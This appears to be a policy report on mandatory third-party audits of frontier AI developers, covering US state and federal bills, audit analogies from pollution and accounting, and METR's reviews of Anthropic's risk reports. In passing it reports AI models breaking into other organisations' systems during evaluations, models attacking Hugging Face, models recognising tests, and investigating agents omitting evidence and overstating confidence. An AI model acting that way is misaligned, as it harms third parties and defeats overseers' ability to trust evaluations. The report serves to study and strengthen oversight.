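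The vote totals are only weak evidence that audits weren't what divided legislators, because the bill changed in many other ways between votes. The state senate passed an early version of SB 53, without audits, by 37 to 0. Audits were later added and then removed, but the final version still passed by only 29 to 8.

Accounts differ on whether New York's RAISE Act requires audits, and how often. CSIS reports that the first version required them but that "fierce opposition" led to the requirement's removal from the signed text. But National Law Review reported that the text the governor signed in December 2025 still required yearly audits, and that nobody had announced whether the planned amendments would keep them. Dougherty describes a single audit when a developer first becomes large enough for the law to apply. Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* describes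 a separate requirement in the June 2025 bill that developers review their own safety protocols every year, which may explain some of the confusion.

*The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime*, an essay that argues for mandatory assessments, criticizes the law for leaving outside involvement almost entirely to developers. The negotiations that removed audits also lowered the maximum fines, from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). A state senator's bill would now require a yearly outside report on whether a developer complies with its framework, according to the text from the New York State Senate.

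In Europe, companies objected that the draft code for the AI Act went beyond the law by requiring outside evaluations, since the Act lets developers evaluate their own models. Their legal point was reasonable, because a code that explains a law shouldn't add major duties to it. Yoshua Bengio, who chaired one of the code's working groups, replied that companies shouldn't "grade their own homework". The final code kept the requirement but let companies skip outside evaluations in some circumstances.

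### What changed in Illinois

SB 315 passed the Illinois Senate by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to 0. All five opponents were Republicans, but most Republican senators supported the bill. Legislators voted on the whole bill, not on the audit clause alone. But the clause was the bill's main addition to the California model, and trade groups had publicly objected to it, so legislators had a clear opportunity to remove it.

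The opponents were largely the same as in California. A TechNet representative told a committee in May that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certification. NetChoice, CCIA and the Chamber of Progress also called the requirement premature, because there were no certified auditors, agreed methods or settled safety standards. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, describes these objections.

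The NYU centre considers this argument weak because developers and auditors have until 2028 to prepare, and the law may itself create demand that leads people to train as auditors and develop standards. The audit is also "relatively modest", because it checks only compliance with a company's own framework. These replies address the complaint about missing safety standards better than the one about subjective judgements. The centre points out that some frameworks contain promises such as "we may also solicit external expert input", which no auditor could meaningfully check.

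Illinois's success is hard to attribute to a mild audit requirement. California's deleted clause was also about compliance, and it would have taken effect in 2030, two years later than Illinois's. Illinois therefore passed a requirement at least as demanding in these respects, less than a year after California dropped its own.

The clearest difference was the position of the largest developers. In 2025, OpenAI criticized state regulation, and Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* argued that removing the audits had made OpenAI's complaints about stifling innovation even weaker. In 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic supported the Illinois bill with the audits in it, and MultiState describes a "sudden change of heart" by a key voice in the debate. Trade groups could no longer claim to represent the whole industry. The support of two leading developers was probably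 more persuasive to legislators worried about driving AI companies away than any argument about auditing methods.

Events may also have helped. The bill's House sponsor, Daniel Didech, alluded to Anthropic's decision to restrict Mythos because of its hacking abilities. The attack on Hugging Face happened after the governor signed the law, so it can't explain the result.

### OpenAI and the coalition letter

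Audits first came before Congress as part of a much more controversial package, the Great American AI Act of June 2026, which combined twice-yearly audits with a three-year freeze on state laws. House Democrats rejected it within hours, and labour unions and consumer advocates also objected, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). They mainly objected to losing state protections, so their opposition to the bill doesn't necessarily mean they oppose audits.

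On July 23, Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, a narrower bill that drew on the larger package. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) lists audits and transparency reports among the bill's main provisions. The bill had five original cosponsors, including Republican Scott Franklin and Democrat Lori Trahan. The sponsors' summary, quoted in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), presented uniform standards as a way to avoid a patchwork of state rules. Franklin stressed that the bill covered only a handful of companies.

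On September 15, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, endorsed the bill's audit requirement at a meeting with lawmakers. This was the first time the company had supported a federal mandate for outside assessment, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. The endorsement is good evidence that OpenAI accepts compulsory audits, but weaker evidence that it would accept every condition attached to them, since it supported only parts of the bill.

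The next day, 20 organisations wrote to Senate leaders that auditing must be "both mandatory and conducted independently". Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) published the letter, whose signatories included Common Cause, Consumer Reports, the Future of Life Institute and the Institute for Family Studies. Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's RAISE Act, also signed. The groups wanted advanced models evaluated before companies use them internally and before public release.

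OpenAI and the coalition supported mandatory audits within a day of each other, but the coalition considered audits only part of an acceptable law. It also wanted the government, "not AI companies", to set binding safety standards, and states to remain free to add stricter rules. The signatories cited the summer's incidents and argued that companies had repeatedly broken the public's trust.

The coalition's position on who should write the standards is more consistent than OpenAI's, because the argument about conflicts of interest applies to writing the rules as well as reporting on them. Defenders of company-written standards can repeat the worry that early binding rules would lock in bad ones. That objection is serious, but it supports giving officials time and expert help more than leaving the job to companies permanently.

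### Three explanations for the broad support

One explanation is that people support audits because the argument for them is sound. This probably accounts for much of the support among researchers, who gain little from audits unless they plan to conduct them. It also fits the debate in Illinois, where opponents mostly objected to the lack of standards and auditors and didn't claim that companies could be trusted to check themselves. But it doesn't explain the timing, because the case for audits was much the same in September 2025, when California dropped them, as it was eight months later.

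People may also support audits because "audit" is vague enough for everyone to imagine the version they prefer. Descriptions of the Illinois law support this explanation. The Washington Examiner's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* describes it as requiring safety audits and "independent inspections of AI systems". According to Wisor, the auditor checks whether a company complies with its own framework. The Transparency Coalition wants auditors to verify that developers follow the law. A reader of the first description would expect someone to test the models, which the other two kinds of audit don't require. Vagueness could easily inflate support in surveys, including the 98% among experts in 2023. It is a less convincing explanation for the companies' support in Illinois, because their lawyers had presumably read the bill.

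The remaining explanation is that audits are the least restrictive of the rules that look strict. A politician can tell voters that independent experts will inspect powerful AI companies, while the companies can still write their own frameworks and release their models. If this is the main reason, developers should favour audits more when stricter rules seem more likely. Consistent with this, OpenAI endorsed a federal audit requirement while senators were negotiating over a power to block releases, and only weeks after its own models had attacked another company. The attack may also have persuaded OpenAI that it needed outside scrutiny, and no public evidence distinguishes the two motives.

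The weakness of this explanation is that trade groups fought audits in Illinois, which suggests they didn't consider them mild. They probably wouldn't have fought a rule that was only for show. Some firms may have feared the precedent more than the first audit, since a legislature that has created auditors can later give them stricter standards.

All three explanations are probably partly true, but they apply to different people. The shared argument best explains why researchers and safety advocates want audits, and vagueness helps explain why so few survey respondents object. The comparison with heavier rules seems the most likely reason for the leading developers' change between 2025 and 2026, although the evidence is circumstantial. If that is the reason, their support would be least reliable for the audits the coalition wants, in which an auditor applies government-written standards.

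## How well audits work, from other industries and from AI so far

Supporters of AI audits generally assume that auditors will find problems and that developers will then fix them. There is little direct evidence for this in frontier AI, because no audit requirement has taken effect. Other industries have had compulsory audits for decades, and researchers ran a randomised trial in one of them.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

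Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to submit a yearly report from a private auditor. The auditor visits in three seasons to measure water and air pollution and sends the results to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, though the rules were otherwise strict on paper. Audit teams needed recertification every two years, a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and an auditor who filed false reports could lose its certificate.

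*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a market where many auditors probably weren't measuring pollution at the plants they audited. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $500) for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000. The regulator considered the reports useless and barely read them.

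The researchers and the regulator randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to a different system, which ran for two years. It changed four things:

- **Assignment.** The researchers picked each plant's auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- **Pay.** Auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- **Re-checking.** Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
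- **Bonuses.** In the second year, the most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

To measure honesty under the old system, the colleges also took readings at some of the other plants without telling the auditors. There, 29% of audit readings falsely showed a plant meeting the pollution standard, and suspiciously many fell just below the limit. Under the new system, false reports of compliance fell by 23 percentage points, or about 80%.

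Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and Duflo and colleagues found that the same firm reported more honestly where the plant couldn't dismiss it. This suggests the problem was mainly the arrangement and not a few dishonest auditors.

The plants also became cleaner. About six months after the last audit visits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the plants under the new system, a modest but real difference. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary.) The dirtiest plants cut their pollution most. They faced the most serious consequences, because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties, including cutting off electricity, for plants far above the limit.

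This is unusually good evidence because it traces the effects of a reform from the auditor's incentives through to pollution. But the four changes were introduced together, so the trial can't show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues think they reinforce one another. For example, random assignment achieves little if the fee is too low to pay for real measurements, and re-checks are a weak threat if a plant can still reward a lenient auditor with more work. The researchers also caution that the results may not apply to other sectors.

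### Enron and the reform of accounting

Financial auditing is older and has much more detailed rules, but its most famous failure involved the same conflict of interest as the old system in Gujarat. Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing in 2000 and another $27 million for consulting and other work. Refusing to sign Enron's accounts would have put both sums at risk.

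Enron hid debts and losses in separate entities that it left out of its accounts. The accounting rules of the time allowed this if, among other things, outsiders supplied at least 3% of an entity's capital. Some of Enron's entities didn't meet that test, but its auditor, Arthur Andersen, approved the accounts anyway. In November 2001 Enron cut its reported profits for the previous four years or so by nearly $600 million, and it went bankrupt the next month. A jury convicted Andersen of obstructing justice after its staff destroyed documents. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then the firm had lost almost all its clients.

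Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. It barred auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit and made the lead partner on each audit rotate every five years. It also created an oversight board that decides who may audit public companies, investigates auditors and fines them. Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission also wanted companies to change audit firms regularly, but Duflo and colleagues note that Congress didn't adopt this. The audited company still pays its auditor, and when Duflo and colleagues wrote in 2013, they knew of no enacted reform anywhere that had fundamentally changed the incentives of third-party auditors.

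The board's inspections show that bad audits remain common, even though the profession is mature and has detailed standards and a dedicated regulator. In 2023 inspectors found serious deficiencies in about 46% of the audits they examined, usually because the auditor hadn't gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. Inspectors concentrate on riskier audits, so the share among all audits is probably lower, and a poorly supported opinion can still be correct.

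Auditors also aren't the main people who expose fraud. Dyck, Morse and Zingales, in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), studied frauds at large American companies that came to light between 1996 and 2004. Auditors revealed only about a tenth of them, fewer than employees did. That share understates what auditors achieve, because it leaves out frauds that companies never attempted for fear of the audit. But the finding is still a reason to want whistleblower protection as well as audits.

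### How far the comparisons apply to frontier AI

The same conflict of interest applies to AI audits, because a frontier developer that could choose its auditor would prefer a lenient one. Legislators can also copy some of the remedies, such as banning auditors from selling consulting to the companies they audit or having a public body inspect auditors' work.

AI has nothing like accounting's settled standards. An accountant can confirm that a company has $40 million in the bank by asking the bank, and two competent accountants should get the same answer. In Gujarat, the colleges could repeat a measurement with the same method at the same outlet. Nobody yet has a comparable way to measure a model's tendency to escape human control.

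Ajeya Cotra, who works at the evaluator METR, thinks talk of auditing is premature. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that companies' claims about loss of control are too vague to verify or disprove, and that no company's claims cover all the important questions. Cotra would rather have outsiders investigate open questions as scientists do and publish as much of the evidence as possible. Companies could then learn from each other's methods, and independent scientists could judge the quality of the evaluators' work.

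Cotra's objection is convincing for adequacy audits but weaker for compliance audits. Checking whether a company kept a promise is fairly similar to the auditors' work in Gujarat, and a second auditor could re-check a sample of it. Enron is also a reason not to expect too much from standards, because its auditor, Andersen, had plenty of them.

The number of companies matters too. Gujarat had hundreds of plants, and 42 audit firms in the first year, so an authority could assign auditors at random and compare their accuracy. Frontier AI has a handful of large developers and few evaluators able to examine them. An authority could still choose the auditor, but it would need many years of results to learn which auditors were reliable.

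### New York City's audits of hiring software

The closest test of a compulsory AI audit is New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023. Employers that use certain automated tools to screen candidates must have an independent auditor check the tools for bias every year. They must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tools.

The required calculation is an "impact ratio". If a tool selects 40% of male applicants and 30% of female applicants, the ratio for women is 30/40, or 0.75. Under a common rule of thumb in American employment law, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign. The city's law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a poor one and keep using the tool.

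For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for audit reports and notices to job candidates. They found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices from 13.

Wright and colleagues don't conclude that the other 373 broke the law, because each employer decides whether the law applies to its software. The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement, and the city's rules interpret that phrase narrowly. A company whose recruiters consider a tool's score alongside other factors may decide that it is exempt. Outsiders can't tell whether a company has an exempt tool, has no tool, or is ignoring the law. The researchers call this "null compliance".

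Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8. Most hiring tools may be fair by this measure, but employers with poor results also had good reasons to drop the tool or decide that the law didn't cover it. Published audits are therefore a poor guide to the tools that employers use.

Enforcement was also weak. The New York State Comptroller reported in December 2025 that the city's consumer agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's staff looked at the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases.

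Illinois's audit law is less exposed to this problem. Its thresholds for computing power and revenue are much clearer than "substantially assist", and if OpenAI or Google failed to publish an audit summary, journalists would notice within days. But a developer can still give auditors less to check, because it writes its own framework.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Frontier developers have voluntarily let outsiders review them, and METR has done much of this work. Its October 2026 review of Anthropic is a useful example because METR published both its conclusion and its doubts.

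Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers *misalignment*, meaning that a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend, among other risks from its models. It argues that the models probably can't do much serious harm in secret, that their known misalignment is mild, that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that monitoring would probably prevent a catastrophe if one of the other claims were wrong. Anthropic concluded that, as of July, the risk of catastrophe was low.

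Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* entirely on the internal version of the report and call the review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any passage but did neither, and METR made only minor changes after Anthropic's comments.

Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk, largely because they thought the models weren't yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They put much less weight on the safeguards or on Anthropic's success in training the models to behave well. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker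 than the public evidence suggested.

An independent evaluator agreed with Anthropic, but its reasons are much less comforting than its conclusion, because an argument that depends on limited capabilities gets weaker with each new model. METR's comment on the monitoring also shows what private access to even a single document can add.

As an audit, however, the review was limited, because METR didn't test the models for it or check Anthropic's account against the company's records. The review arguably falls below the lowest of the four assurance levels that Brundage and colleagues propose.

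### What other reviewers could see and publish

METR's earlier reviews also combined agreement with criticism. In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage work or undermine oversight. It read an unredacted version and agreed that the risk of catastrophe was "very low but not negligible". But it found some mildly misaligned behaviour that Anthropic's tests had missed, and it would have been less confident if the public hadn't already used the model for weeks without a major incident. METR was more critical of Anthropic's reporting on AI that automates research. Its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the company hadn't adequately supported its claim of very low risk.

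Access varied considerably even between reviews of the same company by the same evaluator. When METR (2026) evaluated Claude Mythos 5.1 before its September release, it relied mainly on information from Anthropic and ran a few tests of its own. In October Anthropic began giving a METR team what Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) calls "employee-like access". METR published the results of a high-access assessment in November, in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

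| Review in 2026 | What METR could use | Anthropic's rights over the text | What Anthropic changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| September: Mythos 5.1 | scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, one staff interview, ten business days of access to the model | review and edit | undisclosed edits, if any; METR approved the final text |
| October: misalignment | the internal risk report | veto or redact | minor wording |
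| November: speed of AI research | a private risk report and extensive other non-public data | redact non-public information | removed most of the evidence METR found most informative |

METR saw far more in November than in October, but much less of the important material reached the public. Anthropic justified the redactions by saying the material could help other developers move faster, a legitimate concern that many safety advocates share. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that it had relied on redacted evidence, but readers had to trust its judgement on evidence that METR itself considered open to several interpretations.

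The deeper access showed that one of Anthropic's public statements, though not false, was closer to being false than any outsider could have known. In August Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private report put its central estimate just below two and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's main indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low in July, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

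Critics doubt that METR is independent enough for this work. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. An accountant who had lived with or dated someone at a client would normally have to withdraw from the audit. Gyges adds that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could take away any authority METR has over it.

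METR has been willing to criticise Anthropic in print, which is some evidence against the charge of bias, and its work on Mythos 5.1 was unpaid. The objection about its lack of authority is harder to answer. Gujarat's auditors reported to a regulator that could close a plant, and the plants changed their behaviour, whereas METR reports to the public and to the company that gives it access.

### Why a capable auditor can still miss things

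Weak measurement would limit even an auditor with complete access. Cotra points out that companies report scores on tests of good behaviour, but that training may have taught the models only to do well on such tests. Models also often recognise when someone is testing them, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of how they will behave elsewhere.

An auditor also depends on the developer to hand over complete data, and developers don't always know what they have. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity evaluations. It had found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts in which it thought the model could have reached the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search missed some transcripts. Staff came across the missing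 transcripts in August while preparing material for METR, and found a fourth incident in them. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

The fourth incident happened in January, in an evaluation involving an early version of Opus 4.6. Apparently, neither METR nor Anthropic knew about it in March, when METR took some reassurance from the lack of major incidents in public use. METR's statement was still accurate because this incident happened in an evaluation, but it shows how little a lack of known incidents can mean when nobody has searched thoroughly. It also shows that an outside review can be useful before the reviewer has read anything, because the company has to put its records in order.

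The investigation of the Hugging Face attack had a similar problem. Researchers from METR and Redwood reviewed 1.2 million stored entries and about 1,300 very long transcripts, according to *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026). They reached some of their major findings only after OpenAI supplied more complete data. Nobody could read that much material, so the investigators used AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. The agents repeatedly left out evidence, made mistakes and expressed too much confidence. Future auditors will probably have to rely on AI to read the evidence, but they should at least avoid using the model under investigation.

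Short test windows make rare failures hard to find. Suppose a model does something dangerous in one session out of 100,000, and an evaluator manages 5,000 sessions in ten working days. The chance of seeing even one failure is

1 − 0.99999^5,000 ≈ 0.05,

or 5%. If customers run a million sessions a day, the same failure will happen about ten times on the first day after release. A longer window helps, but access to the company's own monitoring records would help much more, since they cover far more sessions than an outsider could run.

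Finally, a report can be out of date by the time anyone reads it. METR's October review covered Anthropic's models as of July, but by September METR had already evaluated a newer model, Mythos 5.1. One response is to assess a company at regular intervals instead of testing each model at its release. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot of this approach with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI that covered four weeks in February and March. In a later progress report, METR (2026) called the approach much more promising for risks from misalignment.

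### What a clean report is worth

A calculation with invented figures shows how much these weaknesses matter to someone who reads a favourable audit. Suppose 20% of developers have a serious lapse, such as safeguards that don't work as described, and a careful auditor catches 60% of lapses but wrongly reports one at 10% of sound developers.

Out of 100 developers, 20 have a lapse. The auditor catches 12 of them and misses eight. Of the 80 sound developers, eight get a false alarm and 72 get a clean report. So 80 developers get clean reports, and eight of those have a lapse:

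8 / (8 + 72) = 10%.

A clean report has halved the chance of a lapse, from 20% to 10%. That is useful, but it is far from a guarantee.

Now suppose the auditor wants to please its clients. It catches only 20% of lapses and raises false alarms at 2% of sound developers. It misses 16 of the 20 lapses and clears about 78 of the 80 sound developers, so the chance of a lapse after a clean report is

16 / (16 + 78.4) ≈ 17%.

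The reader has learned almost nothing. If the two reports look alike and the reader thinks both kinds of auditor are equally likely, the chance is about 14%.

Developers have an obvious reason to prefer the second, more lenient auditor, which gives clean reports to 94% of them instead of 80%. Sound developers also have a legitimate reason, because the lenient auditor wrongly accuses fewer than two of them, while the careful one wrongly accuses eight. A company with nothing to hide could therefore still press for a more lenient audit.

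Repeating the audit helps less than it seems to. If the careful auditor's mistakes were independent from year to year, two clean reports in a row would leave about a 5% chance that a lapse had persisted through both years. But if the auditor missed a lapse the first time because nobody knows how to test for it, the second audit will probably miss it too.

The calculation also leaves out deterrence, which was arguably the most important result in Gujarat. Suppose two in five developers with a lapse fixed it because they expected a careful audit. The share with a lapse would fall from 20% to 12% before the auditor arrived, and the chance of a lapse after a clean report would be about 6%. A lenient auditor would give developers little reason to fix anything. Deterrence also requires a bad report to have consequences for the developer. In Gujarat a plant could lose its electricity, a far more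 serious threat than the fines in Illinois.

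## Unsettled choices in audit design

Gujarat's pollution auditors became more honest under a system that changed, among other things, who chose and paid them. Legislators who want AI audits have to settle questions such as who chooses and pays the auditor, what standard the auditor applies, and what happens after a bad report. The texts written in 2026 differ on nearly all of these questions.

Illinois's SB 315 is the only American law that makes frontier developers hire an auditor. The main federal proposal, the FRONTIER Act, has two versions. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors for the version introduced in July. In November one of the sponsors, Lori Trahan, published a revision that would give the government much more control over the evaluators. California's ASSURE Act, which Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced on December 7, would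 go further by placing evaluators inside the companies.

| Text | Which companies | What outsiders would do |
|---|---|---|
| SB 315 (Illinois, enacted) | revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year | yearly audit of compliance |
| FRONTIER Act, July version, lower tier | over three years, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | yearly audit of compliance |
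| FRONTIER Act, July version, upper tier | over three years, revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | the same audit, plus continuing assessments of whether precautions are adequate |
| ASSURE Act (California, introduced) | more than $100 million a year spent on frontier research and development | continuing oversight by evaluators based in the company |
| EU Code of Practice (in use) | signatories with the most capable models | evaluations of models, with exceptions |

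A laboratory that has earned $40 million and spent $3 billion on AI over the past three years could have one of the most capable models in the world. Neither SB 315 nor the July bill would require an audit, because the laboratory's revenue is too low, but the ASSURE Act would cover it. The July bill also lets federal officials raise its thresholds but not lower them, which is hard to justify if dangerous models get cheaper to train.

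### Whose standard the auditor applies

An Illinois auditor decides whether a developer has "substantially complied" with Section 10 of the act, according to the text from the Illinois General Assembly. Most of that section concerns the developer's own safety framework, but it also covers transparency reports and bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A company could therefore follow its framework and still get a bad report for exaggerating its safeguards in public.

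The Illinois act puts the duty to report incidents in Section 15, which the auditor doesn't have to check. This is odd, because Illinois will accept a federal rule in place of its own act only if that rule requires audits of incident reporting.

The July bill would use two standards. The yearly audit would again use the company's own framework as its standard, though a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set minimum requirements for frameworks. The largest companies would also need a licensed *independent verification organization*, or verifier, to judge whether their precautions are good enough. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines precautions as good enough if they make a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk.

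That definition is much weaker than it sounds. Suppose a model would bring $300 billion in benefits, and the only catastrophe it could cause would do $500 billion of damage. Read literally, the bill would accept the model as long as the probability of the catastrophe was below

300 / 500 = 60%.

Hardly anyone would accept a risk anywhere near that high. Under the definition, benefits to one group, such as shareholders, can also offset deaths in another, and safety specialists would have to forecast a model's economic value. Verifiers would probably apply a stricter test of their own instead of the literal one.

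The bill partly allows for this. Each applicant for a licence must propose its own benchmarks and methods, and the Under Secretary must find them adequate. Verifiers could then improve their methods without waiting for Congress, but a developer could choose the verifier with the least demanding benchmarks.

Trahan's November revision still wouldn't set the binding government standards that the September coalition letter demanded. The ASSURE Act would add "substantive requirements", including a duty to assess models for catastrophic risk before internal use and before release (Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act*, 2026).

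Officials might lock in bad tests, which is a good reason to let verifiers choose the tests, but not to let them decide how much risk is acceptable. How large a chance of mass death the public should tolerate is a political question, and elected officials seem better placed to answer it than private verifiers.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

In Illinois the developer chooses and pays its auditor. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. These rules prevent the most obvious conflicts of interest, but a developer can still replace a strict auditor with a more lenient one the following year. The act doesn't define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether a firm that earns $5 million a year advising a developer could also audit it. Congress banned most such arrangements for financial auditors after Enron.

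The July FRONTIER Act would also let developers choose their evaluators, although the largest companies would have to choose a licensed verifier to assess their precautions. The November revision would have the government assign evaluators, and the ASSURE Act would have the state assign them.

Developers have some legitimate reasons to want to choose their own auditors. They know which firms understand their systems, and they have to trust the auditor with secrets worth billions of dollars. They might also worry that officials would use assignments to punish a company they disliked. The secret order against Anthropic in June made that fear more plausible. Random assignment from an approved list would reduce the danger, but not by much if the list has only two or three names.

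It is easier to stop developers from paying their auditors directly than to stop them from choosing their auditors. Illinois already charges large developers a share of the state's cost of administering the act. It could collect audit fees the same way and pay the auditors itself. This would remove one of the problems Gujarat's regulator had, even if developers kept some say over who audits them.

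### Who may be an auditor

Illinois has no licence for AI auditors. An auditor needs "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting with experts in the safety of frontier models. It also has to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", which don't yet exist for frontier AI. The developer in effect decides whether its auditor is competent, unless the attorney general later argues in court that the audit didn't count.

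California has started by regulating auditors instead. In September 2026 Governor Newsom signed two laws that create a framework for independent verification organizations (SB 813) and a state registry of AI auditors (AB 1405), as StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reported. The governor's office called them the country's first standards for independent AI audits, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. Despite that headline, California's frontier law, SB 53, still doesn't require developers to hire an auditor.

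The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) describes an earlier version of the registry bill. Auditors would enrol through the state's Government Operations Agency and meet minimum standards whenever a state law required an AI audit. Enrolment shows who offers audits and gives the state a way to hold them to those standards. It is a weaker check than a licence because an official must judge whether an applicant is good enough before granting a licence.

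Virginia's more cautious HB 797 provides for a study of licensing auditors before the state decides whether to create a licence. Waiting is sensible if good audit methods are several years away, but Illinois developers need auditors from January 2028.

The July FRONTIER Act has the most demanding entry rules for verifiers. An applicant would have to disclose its funding, check its staff and leaders for conflicts, and show that it was independent of the AI industry. The Under Secretary would have to revoke a verifier's licence if models it had verified turned out to have inadequate precautions, unless the verifier had identified the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. A verifier could hire specialists for parts of the work, but it would remain responsible for all of it, and the same conflict rules would apply to the specialists.

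Independence from the industry is hard to require of auditors in such a small field. Many of the people who understand frontier models best have worked at the companies that build them or, like some of METR's staff, have close social ties there. A rule strict enough to stop people from auditing their friends would also exclude some of the most capable auditors. Regulators could ban current financial ties outright. For past jobs and friendships, they could require disclosure and keep the people concerned off particular audits.

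### How much the auditor can see

SB 315 gives the auditor "all materials reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of everything the company publishes under the act. It doesn't mention staff or computer systems. An auditor could argue that an interview or a test of the model is necessary, and the company could reply that neither is a "material". Larkfield's auditor learned about the weaker filter from an engineer and might have missed it from documents alone.

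Developers can also set security rules, such as banning copies or requiring the auditor to read files on the premises. These are reasonable precautions against leaks, but the act also lets developers restrict note-taking. An auditor who had to read thousands of pages without notes would struggle to write a reliable report.

The July bill would give auditors access to personnel and systems as well as records. When a verifier assesses one of the largest companies, security rules would have to be "narrowly tailored", and the verifier would have to disclose any important limits on its access. A company that denied access could face a penalty of up to $1 million a day. Illinois has no specific penalty for denying access, so the attorney general would probably have to argue that the company hadn't had a proper audit.

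Of these rules, the requirement to disclose limits on access probably brings the most benefit for the effort involved, because it adds almost no work and helps readers judge how far to trust a clean report. Illinois requires auditors to describe their methods and the kinds of information they reviewed, but not what the company withheld.

Trahan's revision would guarantee evaluators access, and the ASSURE Act would embed them in the company. An embedded evaluator can follow a decision as the company makes it, without relying on records that somebody chose to keep. But evaluators who share an office with a company's staff for two years may come to see things as the company does. The state could limit this by rotating evaluators, though each new one would need months to learn the company's systems.

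### When audits happen

The Illinois audit duty begins on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. From then on, the company must "annually retain" an auditor, but the act sets no deadline for finishing the audit. The duty to have a framework begins on the same day as the audit duty, so an auditor hired in January 2028 would have very little conduct to check. The first useful reports may not appear until late 2028 or 2029.

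Under the July bill, the compliance audit would start within a year of enactment. Verifiers would report on the largest companies at least every six months, and the Under Secretary could order an extra assessment after an incident or a major change to a model. If a verifier concluded that an earlier favourable finding was no longer valid, it would have seven days to report this.

Neither text requires an audit before each release. If a developer releases a new model every two months, a yearly report will cover six models, and several of them may already be obsolete. With reports every six months, a model released at a random time would wait three months on average for the next report. Since users can do a lot of damage in three months, many safety advocates want a check before release.

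Audits before every release could delay products, and they put the auditor under the most pressure when the company is most impatient. They can also miss dangers that arise during internal use, as in the Hugging Face attack. It seems best to combine regular audits of the company with a quicker check of any model that is clearly more capable than the previous one.

The EU's Code of Practice requires signatories to have qualified outsiders evaluate their most capable models as part of the risk assessment, with two exceptions. A developer can skip the outside evaluation if the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process. It can also do so if it looked early for qualified evaluators, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and found none, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

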